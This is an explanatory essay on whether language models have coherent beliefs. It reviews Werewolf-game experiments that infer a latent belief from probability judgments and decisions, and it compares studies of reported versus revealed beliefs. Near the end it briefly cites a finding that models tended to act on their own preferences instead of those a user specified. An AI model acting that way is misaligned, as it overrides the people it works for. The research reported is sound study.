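- In social science, the model read about a survey experiment with two conditions and judged which one had produced the higher average answer.

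One of the 16 questions asked the model for a probability, and two asked it to choose a likelihood from a list. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to vote to expel Jamie. Each question had its own prompt, and the model wrote out its reasoning before every answer.

The latent belief, *z*, lies between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder assume that the stated probability varies randomly around *z*. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assume that

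log [Pr(yes) / Pr(no)] = α_*j* + β_*j* · log [*z* / (1 − *z*)]

The number β_*j* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The two answers are equally likely at one value of *z*, called the threshold. A larger β_*j* makes the model switch more sharply around the threshold, while α_*j* and β_*j* together determine where the threshold is. The table shows two models that both have a threshold of one third.

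| Latent belief that Jamie is a werewolf | 20% | 33.3% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of voting to expel if β = 2 | 20% | 50% | 64% | 90% |
| Chance of voting to expel if β = 10 | 0.1% | 50% | 95% | Almost 100% |

Without these restrictions, a number with enough decimal places could reproduce any set of answers perfectly and still mean nothing, because its first digit could record the first answer, its second digit the second, and so on. In Smolin and Wilder's model, raising *z* has to push all 16 answers in the same direction. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the remaining variation in each answer is independent of the others, so *z* has to account for everything the answers have in common.

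They estimated these relationships from four fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments.

### A vote, a bet and a costly mistake

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in matched sets of three that should lead to the same choice. In one set:

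- One prompt told the model to vote to expel Jamie if the probability that Jamie is a werewolf was at least 33.3 percent.
- Another offered a bet that would gain 2 points if Jamie was a werewolf and lose 1 point if not.
- The last said that failing to expel Jamie if Jamie was a werewolf would cost twice as much as expelling Jamie if not.

Suppose the model's belief is 40 percent, which is above the stated threshold. The bet is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should accept it. Voting to expel Jamie has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, compared with 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for not doing so. The model should therefore act in all three cases. If its belief is 30 percent, the bet is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points, and the expected loss is 0.7 for voting and 0.6 for not voting, so it should not act in any of them. The other sets replace the 2 with 4, 9 or 19, which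 lowers the threshold to 20, 10 or 5 percent.

A model that would expel Jamie but declines the equivalent bet may have the same belief in both cases. Suppose it expels players whenever *z* is above one third but bets only when *z* is above one half, perhaps because it dislikes risk. An observer can still predict both decisions from *z*. But if the model suspects Jamie more than Casey when it votes and Casey more than Jamie when it bets, no single number for each player can explain its choices.

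With Smolin and Wilder's method, we can thus tell whether a change in wording changes a model's belief or only what the model does with that belief. Counting how many answers changed would not show this, so the method helps to answer the objection that language models are too sensitive to wording to have beliefs.

### Stronger and weaker models

The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The other seven were two larger Gemma models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

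Smolin and Wilder measured success partly by how often their predictions put two cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 across the three domains, and they explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and accuracy generally rose with a model's overall ability.

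In a harder test, the researchers estimated the relationship between beliefs and decisions from two of the three wordings and used it to predict decisions under the third. They did the same with the three domains. For the best models, the predicted order was still almost perfect, and the predictions explained about 60 to 80 percent of the variance. Accuracy fell considerably for weaker models.

When Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* only from the three judgments of probability, predictions based on medicine and social science explained less of the variance in Werewolf decisions. This may be because a model needs a different amount of confidence to expel someone than to recommend a medical test. The weaker models also had more trouble giving readable answers about Werewolf. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all 16 answers were readable, which for Llama meant 63 percent of the Werewolf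 cases but 96 percent of the medical ones. Llama's Werewolf result may not hold for the excluded cases.

Adding a second latent number did not improve the predictions in any domain. The second number could have represented, for example, a general readiness to accuse, separate from the belief about a particular player. Allowing a more flexible relationship between *z* and the answers made no difference either.

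For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 percent of the predictive success of all the other answers together. It was a much worse predictor for weak models. Smolin and Wilder also repeated Yamin and colleagues' first test with the inferred belief in place of the stated one. Once they knew *z*, they could learn very little more about the truth from the decisions of highly capable models.

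The effect of wording also depended on the model's strength. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to those in its instructions under all three wordings. Qwen's were further off, and Gemma 3 4B's were further still. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another wording.

But Smolin and Wilder changed only the question and kept the same transcript in every prompt about a given player. GPT-5.2 played the prisoner's dilemma differently when its instructions appeared as a list, and their results do not show whether a similar change to the prompt would alter a newer model's suspicion of Jamie. To find out, they could rename the players or arrange the transcript as a table and infer *z* again.

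### What might the number stand for?

A simple program could pass this test perfectly by counting how often other players had accused Jamie, turning the count into a probability and applying the rule in each prompt. A model that suspected everyone whose name began with J would also do well, because the test measures whether answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are true.

On Stalnaker's account, a belief that Jamie is a werewolf has to depend on whether Jamie is one. A useful test would add a statement by the seer that she inspected Jamie last night and found a werewolf. If earlier events had confirmed that she was the seer, *z* should jump almost to 1. The program that counts accusations would record only one more accusation, and the output of the model that bases suspicion on names would not change.

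The models' consistency might also come from the reasoning they write before each answer. A strong model can write that the chance is about 40 percent, compare this with the threshold and choose accordingly. Stronger models make fewer mistakes in such calculations, which would help to explain why they are more consistent. But answers in one session would not predict answers in another if each session made up its own estimate. The model must therefore be disposed to reach a similar estimate whenever it considers the same transcript.

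For an interpretationist, this is strong evidence of a belief, because one number and a few simple rules predict a wide range of answers, including answers to questions that were not used to estimate the rules. It also fits narrow dispositionalism well. A representationalist would want to know whether the model has an estimate before it starts to write, and whether the estimate causes its decisions. Smolin and Wilder did not look inside the models. They suggest that researchers who do so can use their method to specify what behavior an internal belief should explain.

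### Reported beliefs and revealed beliefs

An observer can also infer a probability from a model's decisions alone and compare it with the one the model reports. Sun, Wang and colleagues did this with artificial data in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (September 2026). They showed a model a table of earlier cases, each with up to five features and an outcome. They asked for the probability of a positive outcome in a new case and, in separate prompts, for nine decisions with thresholds from 10 to 90 percent.

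If a model predicts a positive outcome at every threshold up to 40 percent and a negative one from 50 percent on, its decisions reveal a degree of belief between 40 and 50 percent. If it predicts a positive outcome at 30 percent, a negative one at 40 and a positive one again at 50, no single degree of belief explains its decisions. The table shows how often each model switched its prediction just once.

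| | No features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 85.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 100% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, without reasoning | 71.4% | 44.5% |

When there was a single switch, reported and revealed beliefs agreed closely for the first three models in the table and less well for Llama and Qwen. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for a decision, it reliably chose the right action with reasoning, but only 87 to 90 percent of the time without it. So some of its inconsistency without reasoning came from trouble weighing the consequences.

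Sun and colleagues also found that training can improve a model's decisions without improving its reports. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to decide when to issue hail warnings, and rewarded it only for good decisions. Its losses fell by 0.184 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the part due to inaccurate reported beliefs fell by only 0.020. Its decisions also matched its reported beliefs 12 percentage points less often after training, so its reports of how likely hail was would poorly explain its warnings. On Stalnaker's definition, the decisions are a better guide to what it believes than the reports.

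### Evidence against coherent beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger gaps between reported beliefs and actions. They asked seven models how likely future events were, then had them bet on the events at a prediction market's odds. In the best case, 79 percent of a model's bets were on the side its stated confidence favoured. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often placed more than half their bets on the other side.

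When the researchers changed how the models should value money, each model mostly bet on the same side as before. Each model's bets therefore had a stable pattern, but the pattern did not follow from the model's stated confidence.

One possible explanation is that the models backed the outcome they thought more likely and ignored the price. If a model thinks an event has a 60 percent chance and the market price implies 80 percent, it should bet against the event, because that side is underpriced. A model that backs the likelier outcome will bet on the event instead. Pal and colleagues first checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but this check would not have detected such a habit, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. The models might also have revised their beliefs when they saw the market's odds. This would explain why they bet less, but it would explain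 why they bet on the opposite side only if they revised their beliefs past the market's estimate.

The two studies also define consistency differently. Suppose a model accepts a 2:1 bet only if it is at least 60 percent confident. Smolin and Wilder would estimate a threshold of 60 percent and predict its bets well. By Pal and colleagues' standard, it wrongly declines the bet whenever its confidence is between 33.3 and 60 percent. A model can therefore have a belief that predicts its bets and still bet badly.

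Pal and colleagues' models were also older than the strongest ones Smolin and Wilder tested, but the models' weakness alone does not explain the results. In another experiment, the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed the answer. GPT-4o usually defended its confident answers more than its doubtful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, although a strong model for its time, did this no better than small open-weight models. Across all the experiments, a model's consistency was only weakly related to the accuracy of its confidence. Pal and colleagues suggest that their methods may have measured the models' confidence badly, or that the models may have had no fixed confidence to measure.

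Another source of doubt is how the models' beliefs change. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of getting language models to take new evidence into account. With some, the models changed their beliefs almost as Bayes' rule requires, while with others they seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong, so reasoning correctly from them could give worse results.

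This does not contradict Smolin and Wilder, who stopped each game at one point and asked all their questions about the same transcript. A model could have a coherent belief at that point but have reached it by a poor method, or revise it badly as the game went on. They could test this by stopping the same game at several successive turns and comparing the changes in *z* with the evidence in each new statement.

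Beliefs about different players may also be inconsistent with each other. If two of the six other players are werewolves, Alex's probabilities for the six should add up to 2. Smolin and Wilder inferred a separate number for each case, so their predictions could succeed even if a model's probabilities for the six added up to 4. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from separate conversations often break such rules, while stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation. If so, a model might have a consistent set of beliefs about the players only within one conversation.

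### Does the model suspect Jamie, or only one instance of it?

Each of the 16 answers about Jamie came from a different session. If Jamie seems suspicious in one session and innocent in another, it is unclear what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder mention these candidates: the model, an instance of it, and the model while it plays a particular persona. They cite philosophical papers on the choice: David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), and Beckmann and Butlin's *Where Is the Mind?* (2026).

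To compare the model with its instances, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every domain. They then continued each one five times, asking for a probability each time. If the belief depended only on the model and the transcript, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning.

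About half of the variance in the answers to a given case depended on which reasoning preceded them. As a simplified example, suppose a model answers 20 and 40 percent after one piece of reasoning, and 40 and 60 percent after another. The overall average is 40 percent, and the variance is (20² + 0² + 0² + 20²)/4 = 200. The two pieces of reasoning have averages of 30 and 50 percent, and the variance between these averages is 10² = 100. The reasoning therefore accounts for half of the variance, and the other half remains even when the reasoning is the same.

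The figure covers only variation among repeated answers about the same player, not differences between players, so it doesn't mean that half of a model's belief comes from its reasoning. A model could give one player between 5 and 15 percent and another between 80 and 90 percent in every session, even if half of the small variance within each range depended on the reasoning.

In a further experiment, the researchers used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. They could usually predict a decision better from answers that followed the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning about the same case were still useful. So it makes sense to credit the model with a general tendency to suspect Jamie, and to credit an instance with a more definite belief once it has reasoned about the case. Similarly, a juror may tend to distrust a witness, but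 how firmly she believes he is lying can depend on which parts of his testimony she has just gone over.

The instance may also be repeating a conclusion it already wrote. The researchers did not ask for a number in the initial reasoning, but the model may have included one or ended with a phrase such as "highly suspicious". They could remove such conclusions, keep the arguments for them, and ask for the probability again. If the answers still depended on the reasoning, the arguments would have shaped the belief.

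The experiment did not test personas. An experimenter could ask a model to answer as a cautious judge and as an impulsive villager, placing several different pieces of reasoning before each persona's answers. If the judge expelled fewer players but gave the same probabilities, the two personas would share a belief but act on it differently. If their probabilities also differed, whatever reasoning came first, the persona would be a better candidate for the holder of the belief.

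### Judging recorded games

Each model in these experiments answered isolated questions about a Werewolf game that other models had already finished. Its vote could not expel anyone, and it never had to persuade other players or face the consequences of its mistakes in the next round. A belief that predicts 13 hypothetical decisions may be less useful for predicting a player who has to choose whom to question, what to reveal and when to keep quiet. Researchers could test this in a live game by recording the model's probabilities in separate copies of the session and checking whether they predict its next moves.

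Smolin and Wilder's results are also much better evidence of beliefs than of desires. For 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt told the model which probability, payoffs or costs to use, so its choices reveal little about what it would want without such instructions. Sun and colleagues cite another paper by Yamin's group, which found that models tended to act on their own preferences instead of the ones a user had specified.

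Only the remaining decision didn't specify how bad each mistake would be. The model had to imagine the final daytime vote of the game and say whether it would vote to expel Jamie. Suppose it would do so only if it thought the probability that Jamie was a werewolf was at least 60 percent. At that threshold, a 40 percent chance of expelling a villager must seem as bad to it as a 60 percent chance of sparing a werewolf, so it must consider expelling a villager 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as bad as sparing a werewolf. This is a little evidence about what the model cares about, though it may just have adopted a usual standard of proof.

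We would learn more about the model's desires from a live game in which it is a werewolf. It would know who the other werewolf was, so we would not have to guess what it believed about who the werewolves were. If it accused villagers, defended its partner while the others trusted her, and turned against her once it could no longer save her, a desire for the werewolves to win would explain all three. The experimenter could then change the rules so that werewolves win only if both survive. A model that wanted to win should now keep defending its partner, while one that had only learned to abandon a doomed partner would still turn against her.
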